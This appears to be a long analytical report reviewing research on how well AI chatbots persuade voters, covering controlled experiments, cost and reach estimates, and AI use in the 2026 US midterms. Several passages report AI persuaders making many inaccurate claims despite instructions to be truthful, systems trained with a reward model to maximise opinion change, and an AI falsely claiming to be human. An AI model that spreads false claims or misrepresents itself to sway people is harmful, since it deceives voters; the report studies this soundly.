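Other research is mostly consistent with this. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over a single generic one. The literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions an apparent exception, in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents. But this doesn't show that the information helped, which would require GPT-4 to do better with it than without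 it.

### Richer data and longer contact

More data of the same kind probably won't change much. In the GPT-4 experiment, messages tailored to nine characteristics were not clearly more persuasive than messages tailored to one. The systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had much better information than a voter file provides, because participants had just explained in their own words why they held their views. Using that information still added less than a point of persuasion, and few campaigns will ever have it for voters they haven't spoken to.

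*Sensed but Not Told* studies AI persuasion that adapts to hidden physiological signals, which people don't knowingly provide. Its review of earlier work gives some reason for caution. In past experiments, varying an AI system's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) finds that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did across levels of personalisation, not just when the appeals were most heavily tailored.

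In politics, too, people may say that a tailored message moved them without acting on it. *Effects of an issue-based microtargeting campaign* (2022) describes a field experiment in a multi-party system. Microtargeted mail raised people's stated likelihood of voting for the party that sent it, but not the party's actual votes. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest change in votes.

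Personal data may be more useful for choosing which voters to target, especially if a campaign collects it by asking voters what they think, as the Oregon group did. An AI system could ask many more people, provided they are willing to answer, and the campaign could then send the same letter to all the promising ones.

The effect of longer contact is harder to judge, because none of these experiments tested an assistant that talked with the same person for months. Such an assistant could notice which kinds of argument had changed that person's mind before, instead of guessing from age or party. This would be difficult, because the assistant could try only one argument at a time, and the earlier conversation or the news might change what the person thought before it tried the next.

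## How well conversational AI persuades

Most research on AI persuasion measures a single typed conversation of about ten minutes.

### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. A participant, usually someone paid to take online surveys, rates a candidate or a policy from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns the participant to a persuasive conversation or to a comparison group, which often chats with an AI system about something unrelated, such as recycling.
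3. The participant and the AI system exchange messages. The system has instructions to argue for one side.
4. The participant gives the rating again.

The result is a simple difference:

effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the comparison group

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. People's final ratings differ mainly because their views differed to begin with, and researchers can make the comparison more precise by using the first rating to adjust for that. In an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, the first rating explained roughly 94% of the variation in the last one. At that level, researchers need only about a sixteenth as many participants as they would without the adjustment.

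A candidate's average rating can rise a lot without gaining the candidate many votes. If ten voters who rate a candidate at 30 all move to 40, the average rises by ten points, but the candidate probably gains no votes. If instead one of the ten moves from 45 to 55 and the others don't change, the average rises by only one point, but the candidate may gain a tenth of the votes. It therefore helps to distinguish scale points, which measure ratings, from percentage points, which measure shares of people.

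### Conversations about real candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how well AI systems could persuade voters in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked with a system that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US experiment, they exchanged three rounds of messages with a system instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to what the participant cared about. Participants knew the system would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

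These election experiments had no neutral comparison group, so the table shows the gap between people who talked with one candidate's AI system and people who talked with the other's. If the two systems were equally persuasive, each accounted for about half the gap.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference (scale points) | Gap in stated vote for each candidate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
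| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, run-off | not measured separately | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

In these elections, points on the rating scale were a fair guide to what people said they would do. The difference between countries matters more. Americans moved less than a third as far as Canadians and Poles, probably because more of them had already made up their minds. The regression that explained 94% of the variation in Americans' final ratings explained only about 79% in the other two countries.

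A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced the largest shifts. Among people without strong views, those who talked with an AI system arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 scale points more favourable to the measure than those who heard the case for "no". Human campaigns also do better on ballot measures than in general elections, so party loyalty and familiar arguments seem to hinder AI systems too.

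David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Scientific American that a couple of points in the presidential race was "not a huge effect". But the pro-Harris system moved likely Trump voters 3.9 scale points towards her, which Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put at about four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

Canvassing is a tougher standard. After talking with the pro-Harris system, participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than before. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained a month later. If stated votes faded at the same rate, about 0.7 points would remain. Kalla and Broockman's average for personal contact late in a general election was 0.58 points,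 with an interval that reached 1.66. In a presidential race, then, an AI conversation may have no lasting advantage over a visit from a canvasser.

The systems also somewhat mobilised their own candidate's supporters. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump system rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 scale points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. Harris supporters rated theirs 2.1 points higher after talking with the pro-Harris system than after talking with the pro-Trump one. More than half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among supporters who hadn't, the gaps were four to five points. Neither system noticeably discouraged the other side's supporters from voting.

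This result didn't replicate well. In Canada there was no clear effect on turnout intentions for either candidate, and in Poland there was a clear effect only among Trzaskowski's supporters. Some of the apparent gains in Canada also look like random variation in people's answers. Among Carney supporters who talked with the pro-Carney system, the stated chance of voting rose by 5.4 points for those who had first put it below 100%, but fell by 1.2 points for those who had started at 100%.

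The systems were less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts and evidence. The gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 scale points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Vargiu and Nai report that most of the systems' claims were accurate, but that systems arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country, despite instructions to be truthful.

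### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which found little benefit from personal data, also tested many other features that might make an AI system persuasive. The researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 issues and included a neutral comparison group. On average, the versions tested moved people by 9.4 scale points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, which moved readers by 6.9 points.

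Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 scale points. The cleanest evidence comes from open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, where the gain was 1.8 points.

Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Their developers used different post-training, which shapes how a model responds after it has learned from large amounts of text. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. By the study's estimates, training a model with a hundred times as much computation would produce a smaller gain. Grok-3 was thought to have used about 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, yet it was less persuasive than the newer of the two versions.

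The researchers also tried to train models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method is the closest that this research comes to the way AlphaZero learned:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind, along with the ratings before and after.
2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the conversation so far how much the person's view would change.
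3. In new conversations, the system sent whichever of the persuader's draft replies the reward model scored highest.

Using a reward model to choose among draft replies added 2.3 scale points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it. A version of Llama with eight billion parameters, which is small for a language model, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained an average of only 0.6 points over their 9.8 without it, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

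Scoring replies therefore worked better than copying successful conversations. But unlike AlphaZero, which was rewarded for the result of the game, this system was rewarded based on a prediction of how a person would answer a survey minutes later. Because each conversation took up a real person's time, it also had only tens of thousands of conversations to learn from, compared with AlphaZero's tens of millions of games.

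Simply telling a model to use facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model. It moved people by 10.6 scale points, compared with 8.3 under the basic instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques that human persuaders use did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

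Many of those claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of claims across the whole study accurate. It judged 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims accurate when the model was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI system combining the most persuasive features could move people by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

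When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to be what persuades people. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A campaign that rewarded a system only for changing minds would therefore give it no incentive to avoid these errors.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

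The models in that study date from May 2025 or earlier. Joshua Kalla, who ran the canvassing experiments with David Broockman, later helped to test newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) recruited 19,145 people and tried to change their views on a $15 minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who supported each policy, so their effects are in percentage points.

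In the August 2025 experiment, conversations with an AI system raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and couldn't answer objections, whereas a typical conversation lasted seven turns and contained 614 words from the AI system. A person typing for that long might also have raised support more than the video did, so the result doesn't show that AI systems argue better than people.

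The human figure for the minimum wage is even less direct. A technical fault left viewers looking at a blank page, so Chen and colleagues adjusted a result from an earlier experiment for differences between the participants. That gave 5.9 percentage points for the video and 13.6 for the conversations.

The comparison between models is more informative, because they were all given the same task. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive on the minimum wage, with an effect of 16.7 points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 followed with 14.5 and 13.6, and Grok 4 came last with 10.7. The order was the same for immigration, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish between the models.

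Instructing models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok somewhat but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A campaign can't assume that an instruction that worked on an older model will work on a newer one.

Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the conversations. People's views moved further in conversations where the AI system suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. Citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. But a system may suggest an action because the person already seems to agree, so the association doesn't show that the suggestion persuaded anyone.

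### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

A fair test of human persuaders against AI would put both in the same chat window and give the humans good reasons to try hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with a person or an AI system and weren't told which. The AI models were instructed to use information.

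Some of the human persuaders had qualified through a four-round tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers among these three groups could win up to £1,000.

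| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of humans (scale points) | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

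Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. The largest estimated effect was 9.9 scale points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems in the same experiments. The individual estimates are rough because debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment. But very few people's results exceeded the AI average by a statistically significant margin, fewer than would be expected by chance alone.

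The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI system that had beaten them and see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind. The tool also showed them what the AI system would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI systems still had a 4.1-point advantage.

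Slowing the AI systems down and shortening their messages closed the gap with coached debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI system produced 294 words in less than a second. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made the systems wait as long as a debater would and write messages of similar length. The models kept missing the word limit, so the researchers adjusted it daily until the average length was right. The difference between the AI systems and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

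When limited to human speed and length, the AI systems were about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after two rounds of preparation. This means their advantage came from producing more text rather than from better judgement about what to write. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

Much of the AI's advantage may depend on the debates being typed. The debaters managed about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. A canvasser on a doorstep can talk at that speed and build rapport in ways that a chat window doesn't allow. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so the debaters couldn't paste in prepared evidence. A campaign's texting team could paste it in, or let an AI system draft its replies.

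The number of checkable claims seems to explain most of the pattern. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 per conversation, and a slowed one about 12. This number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AI systems, and adjusting for it eliminated the difference between AI systems and humans. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

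This fits *Levers* well but is harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues, who found no general benefit from instructions to use information. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a conversation featured named sources and numbers, and a system can make many checkable claims without either. But the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned in the expert comparison, so its link to persuasion may partly reflect other things that persuasive conversations have in common.

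Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. If a campaign held AI conversations in January, little of their effect would remain by November. It would have to hold or repeat them close to polling day, when voters have been hardest to persuade in field experiments.

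### From opinions to actions

A campaign ultimately needs people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real British petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the voting system. Signing took some effort, because people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

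Conversations with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, replaced two of the eight petitions and gave the models instructions designed to get people to act, so it isn't clear which change caused the larger effect.

The versions that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

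These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because they compare so few versions. A rough calculation gives an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the data would also fit a moderate relationship. The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions in both experiments. In the first, it produced no more signatures than other instructions did, and in the second it produced the fewest:

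| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in petition signing |
|---|---|
| A free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Helping people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 pp |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

The explanation may be the difference between persuasion and mobilisation. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but they produced signatures mainly among people who did. Supporters don't need more facts, but they may need a reason to act now.

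If a campaign trained its own system and rewarded it for changing people's ratings, as the reward model in *Levers* did, the system would probably learn to fill conversations with facts. Going by the petition results, using that system to mobilise supporters would produce about 500 fewer actions per 10,000 conversations than using one that helped people make a plan. The campaign wouldn't see this problem in its training data, because every measure there would be improving.

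The solution is to reward the system when people take the action the campaign wants. That is possible for donations and sign-ups. For turnout, the system would have to learn from a primary or an earlier race, and for persuasion the campaign would still have to rely on survey answers.

Petition signing is also only a proxy for voting. People could sign within minutes of the conversation and without leaving home, and nobody was urging them to do the opposite. Voting requires them to remember weeks later and possibly stand in a queue.

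Despite this mismatch, some results about opinions do carry over to behaviour. In the fourth experiment of the expert comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Because the best way to change opinions wasn't the best way to change behaviour, the researchers told the AI system to explain what a donation would achieve. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence, so AI systems beat human canvassers at changing behaviour as well as opinions. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

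### Paid and attentive participants

Nearly all of these results come from people who were paid to take part in a study, typically at about £12 an hour in the British experiments. The conversations in the expert comparison lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants in *Levers* could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already set the time aside, unlike a voter who gets an unexpected message.

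People who avoid political surveys may also respond differently once they are in a conversation. In the expert comparison, the AI systems had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so the advantage doesn't depend on one type of participant. But every subgroup consisted of volunteers, so these results can't show how people who avoid such studies would react.

Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain an effect still visible months later. That is a good argument for the 1.9 scale points that remained, but politeness or passing enthusiasm could still account for some of the other 11.

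Most of the experiments were also about policies, and people's views on policies are easier to change than their choice between two parties. Each participant heard from only one side, but a voter in a contested race might talk with both candidates' AI systems. Lin and colleagues gave opposing systems to different people, so even their study can't show how much of the effect remains after someone has heard both.

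## Reach, cost and the rival campaign's response

Volunteers in a paid study have already agreed to talk, but a campaign has to find its own listeners. Most of the people it contacts will ignore it, some who listen will change their minds only briefly, and the rival is contacting voters too. What the campaign gains is whatever is left at the end of this chain:

net switches = N × r × c × s × k − R

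Contacting voters changes a campaign's lead by 2(N × r × c × s × k − R) votes. N is the number of people contacted, r the share who reply, c the share of replies that turn into real conversations, s the share of conversations that change a vote, and k the share of those changes that last until polling day. R is the number of voters the rival wins over in the meantime. The result is doubled because each net switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Since the first five terms are multiplied together, a very persuasive AI system still gains little if hardly anyone replies.

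### From a text message to a vote

Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported Chris Taylor, worked with Convos, a company that sells AI texting software, to text voters it had identified as undecided. A "virtual assistant" offered to answer their questions about Taylor's record, using only material from the group. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded.

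In the table, the first two rows use the group's figures. The rates in the other three are assumptions.

| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Received a text | | 1,100,000 |
| Replied | 0.9% | 10,000 |
| Had a real conversation | 100% (assumed) | 10,000 |
| Changed their vote | 3% (assumed) | 300 |
| Still voted that way on polling day | one third (assumed) | 100 |

The 3% is close to the shift in stated votes in the experiment on the 2024 presidential election, and a third is roughly the share of the preference shift that remained a month later. If Lazar's side won nobody over in the same way, 100 voters switching from Lazar to Taylor would have added 200 votes to Taylor's winning margin, which was about 300,000.

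These assumptions may be too pessimistic, because a leaflet raised support by about 9 points in North Carolina's nonpartisan court race. One of the Wisconsin messages mentioned going to the polls "on Tuesday", so the effects of at least some conversations had only days to fade. If 9% of the conversations had changed a vote and every change had lasted, 900 votes would have switched. But someone who replies only to ask where to vote hasn't had a persuasive conversation, so the third row is certainly too optimistic.

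The reply rate may also have been higher than 0.9%, since the group gave only a minimum. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with his AI system. At that rate, the Wisconsin effort would have produced nearly 19,000 conversations and about 190 lasting switches. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that 3 million texts had led to 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%.

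Vendors sometimes quote much higher response rates. In July, a partner at Vector said that 5% to 10% of people respond, according to KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms*. But the firm's totals at the time implied about one conversation per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted people more than once or if many replies didn't lead to a conversation.

To add one point to its lead in an election of 1.5 million votes, a campaign needs 7,500 voters to switch from its rival and not switch back before voting. If one conversation in a hundred achieves this, the campaign has to hold 750,000 conversations, enough for half of all voters.

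Volunteers get more conversations from each attempt. In the 2025 Wisconsin court race, the Working Families Party's canvassers and callers held 25,605 conversations from 661,330 contact attempts, or almost 4%, according to the party's *WFP Memo* (2025). America Votes (2025), a progressive organisation, reports that its whole coalition held 136,000 conversations from more than half a million doors and 2 million phone calls. These are the groups' own figures, and they don't measure how many votes changed. But the coalition's total is more than ten times the number of conversations reported for the AI assistant a year later. The assistant's main advantage was that it didn't need thousands of volunteers.

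### The price of a conversation

The Wisconsin texts would have cost $55,000 even at an assumed 5 cents per person, which is less than a quarter of the price in VoteAmerica's 2018 test. That works out to $5.50 for each reply and $550 for each lasting switch in the table.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated these costs by recruiting people themselves. They first ran a survey experiment in which an AI conversation and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later, so they counted one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations. Then they tried three ways of getting people to talk to the system:

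| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads that offered $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey website, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

They compared these with unskippable YouTube ads at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view. They assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would persist outside a survey. That leaves an effect of 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

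AI looks cheaper in this comparison almost entirely because the two methods were treated differently. Chen and colleagues reduced the ads' effect by 99% and didn't reduce the conversations' effect at all. The remaining 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median estimate was 14%. At the median, persuading a voter with ads would cost about $7, which is less than the conversations would cost even if their whole survey effect survived.

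It is reasonable to expect conversations to keep more of their effect outside the survey than ads do, because a person who types a reply is at least paying attention. For conversations to be cheaper, though, the share they keep has to be 48 to 74 times as large. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they may have overstated how well the AI system would work. People they recruited on Prolific engaged with it more than people who came through Meta, and of the 102 who answered the $1 offer with at least one message, only 73 sent a second.

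The 5-point effect is also for a policy rather than a candidate. If a conversation about a presidential candidate has a lasting effect of 0.7 points, as the 2024 experiment suggests, winning over one voter costs about $530 at $3.68 per conversation.

Making the model free would hardly reduce these prices, because only 5 cents of the $3.68 went on running the AI system and the rest went on finding someone to talk to it. A more persuasive model would save more, since doubling the effect of a conversation would halve the cost per persuaded voter. The models in this research date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have done better against campaign videos.

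Reaching enough people is also a problem. The Meta ad that offered payment reached 8,253 people and led to those 73 conversations of two messages or more. At the same rate, an ad seen by 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, if the effect were as large as in the survey. In a state with five million voters, it would persuade about 2,200. A university placed these ads, and people may be less willing to respond to a campaign.

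### Reach matters more than skill

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* gives a general reason to look at reach first. A message's total effect is the number of people who see it times its average effect on each person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience therefore usually has more total effect than a very persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

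AI systems fit this pattern. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive model had about one and a half times the effect of the least persuasive one on the issue of the minimum wage. If Defend Our Courts had switched from the least persuasive model to the most persuasive, and everything else had stayed the same, it would have gained about 50% more lasting switches. It could have achieved the same gain by raising its reply rate from 0.9% to 1.4%.

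A campaign can't compare posts with conversations by counting the people each reaches, because a glance at a post is not equivalent to ten minutes of conversation. It also can't simply choose to have a large audience. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay describe attention as the main bottleneck for AI-made misinformation, because voters already see more messages during an election than they can take in. Attention limits honest campaign material too. Simon and Altay expect more effect where few other messages circulate, which is a reason to watch judicial and local races more closely than presidential ones.

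### The people who don't reply

More than a million people in Wisconsin received a text and didn't answer it. If one in 10,000 of them had turned against Taylor because of the text, she would have lost about 110 votes to Lazar, more than the 100 the table shows her gaining.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, provide some evidence on how people react to this kind of contact. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue they cared about. Each participant then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said a human or a chatbot would do the talking, and whether it said the aim was to inform or persuade.

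The table shows how much the answers changed when the campaign used a chatbot instead of a person. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

| Reaction | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Wish to avoid campaigns in future | 0.38 | 0.50 |
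| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The result in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People disliked the idea of a campaign chatbot but were about as willing to talk to one as to a person. Using AI therefore shouldn't reduce the reply rate in the chain much, but the campaign may lose some goodwill among everyone it contacts. Those people might also be harder to reach next time.

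Open attempts to persuade caused a similar reaction even when a human made them. The penalties for using AI and for openly trying to persuade didn't reinforce each other, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In Britain, parts of the penalty for using AI were smaller when the campaign was openly trying to persuade.

These results don't measure votes. The participants read a description instead of receiving a message, and they were thinking about a campaign that opposed them on something important. Undecided voters may mind less. Voters may also blame the group that sends the texts instead of the candidate. When Wisconsin Public Radio asked about the AI assistant, Taylor's spokesperson said the campaign couldn't control outside groups.

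Some people may even prefer a chatbot. British participants who usually avoid political conversations reacted more favourably to AI contact, relative to human contact, than other participants did. The American result was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a Democratic-aligned group, told CBS News that chatbots may reach people who don't want to talk to a stranger at the door, and these results give her argument some support.

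A campaign could try to avoid the penalty by not mentioning AI. Most states allowed this in 2026, though North Dakota and California required campaigns to disclose an AI assistant in the first message. Hiding the AI gains little once the conversation starts. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, an AI system that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. A rival that found out could also tell every voter.

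### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI in 2026 for much more than texting. The American Association of Political Consultants found that 83% of campaign strategists and consultants regularly used it for their work, according to the Hindustan Times. Voters don't see most of this use. Swing Left, a progressive group, had its canvassers record voice memos after talking with voters, and AI software analysed hundreds of them to help campaigns adjust their messages. This could speed up the way campaigns already learn from voters, but the memos cover only what volunteers remembered from talking with people who opened the door.

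The texting systems also collect data. Convos scores each person who replies from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign) and sends the campaign the transcripts. Parsi used these to phone voters who disagreed with him. A conversation can help a campaign decide whom to contact again even if it changes nobody's mind.

Spending on texting was modest. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, a company with an AI texting platform. That would buy about 46,000 conversations at the cost per conversation that Chen and colleagues achieved through unpaid Meta ads. At the rates assumed for Wisconsin, those conversations would produce about 460 lasting switches.

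Far more money went into AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, published its counts during the campaign. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the figures for May and September. The Hindustan Times gives the pre-election figures, and NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* gives the final ones.

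| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | somewhat under 83% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% |
| Later, before the vote | at least 220 | more than $137 million | 88% |
| After the vote | not given | at least $187 million | over 90% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the final total was more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle. This implies that the 2024 figure was about $60,000, so the multiple is large mostly because spending started near zero. Spending on all political advertising in the 2026 cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). AI-made ads therefore accounted for less than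 3% of the cycle's ad spending.

The count misses some ads because researchers relied on disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing to find them, and federal law doesn't require a disclaimer. In September, ads without any AI disclaimer accounted for 78% of the identified spending. An AI-edited background is also harder to notice than a deepfake of an opponent. If Democrats mostly used AI in ways that viewers couldn't see, the true partisan gap is smaller than the one in the table.

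### Why the losses don't measure the ads' effect

Many of the Republicans who benefited from these ads lost, but that doesn't show the ads failed, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. NHPR quotes strategists from both parties who thought the ads had made little difference.

Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas shows why election results alone can't establish whether AI-made ads work. In the Republican primary, an AI-made ad showed his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. In the general election, his campaign and supporters made several deepfake ads about the Democrat, James Talarico, and Paxton lost. He could have won the primary without the ad, and could have lost to Talarico by more without the deepfakes.

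Comparing races with AI-made ads to races without them wouldn't reliably show whether the ads worked. Nearly all the spending supported one party, so anything else that hurt Republicans in 2026 would look like an effect of the ads. Campaigns that are behind also have more reason to gamble on an unfamiliar technique, which would make the ads look harmful even if they helped.

Random assignment would remove these biases, but elections are too few and too unpredictable to detect a small effect this way. Suppose a randomly chosen half of a set of races received AI-made ads, and each lead differed from its forecast by about 4 points. Detecting a one-point effect on the lead would take roughly 500 races, more than the 435 seats in the House. A campaign would do better to randomise areas within a state.

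The post-election reports don't contain such a test. Deck gives spending totals, and NHPR adds the opinions of strategists and voters. NHPR also cites a University of California San Diego survey in which 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, but the survey didn't measure whether they had. One voter remembered thinking that an ad was "so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details. His reaction is plausible evidence that some ads were ineffective, but people often misjudge what influenced them.

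### When both sides campaign well

A tool can also work as promised and still not change the result, because the other side has it too. In a 1993 paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King asked why American presidential polls move so much during a campaign when forecasters can often predict the result months earlier from things like the state of the economy. They argued that campaigns help voters work out which candidate suits their existing interests and values, so by polling day most voters end up about where the forecast put them.

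The predictability of elections depends on both sides campaigning about equally well. If one candidate stopped, the other's arguments would go unanswered and the result could move away from the forecast. A predictable election therefore does not prove that campaigning is useless.

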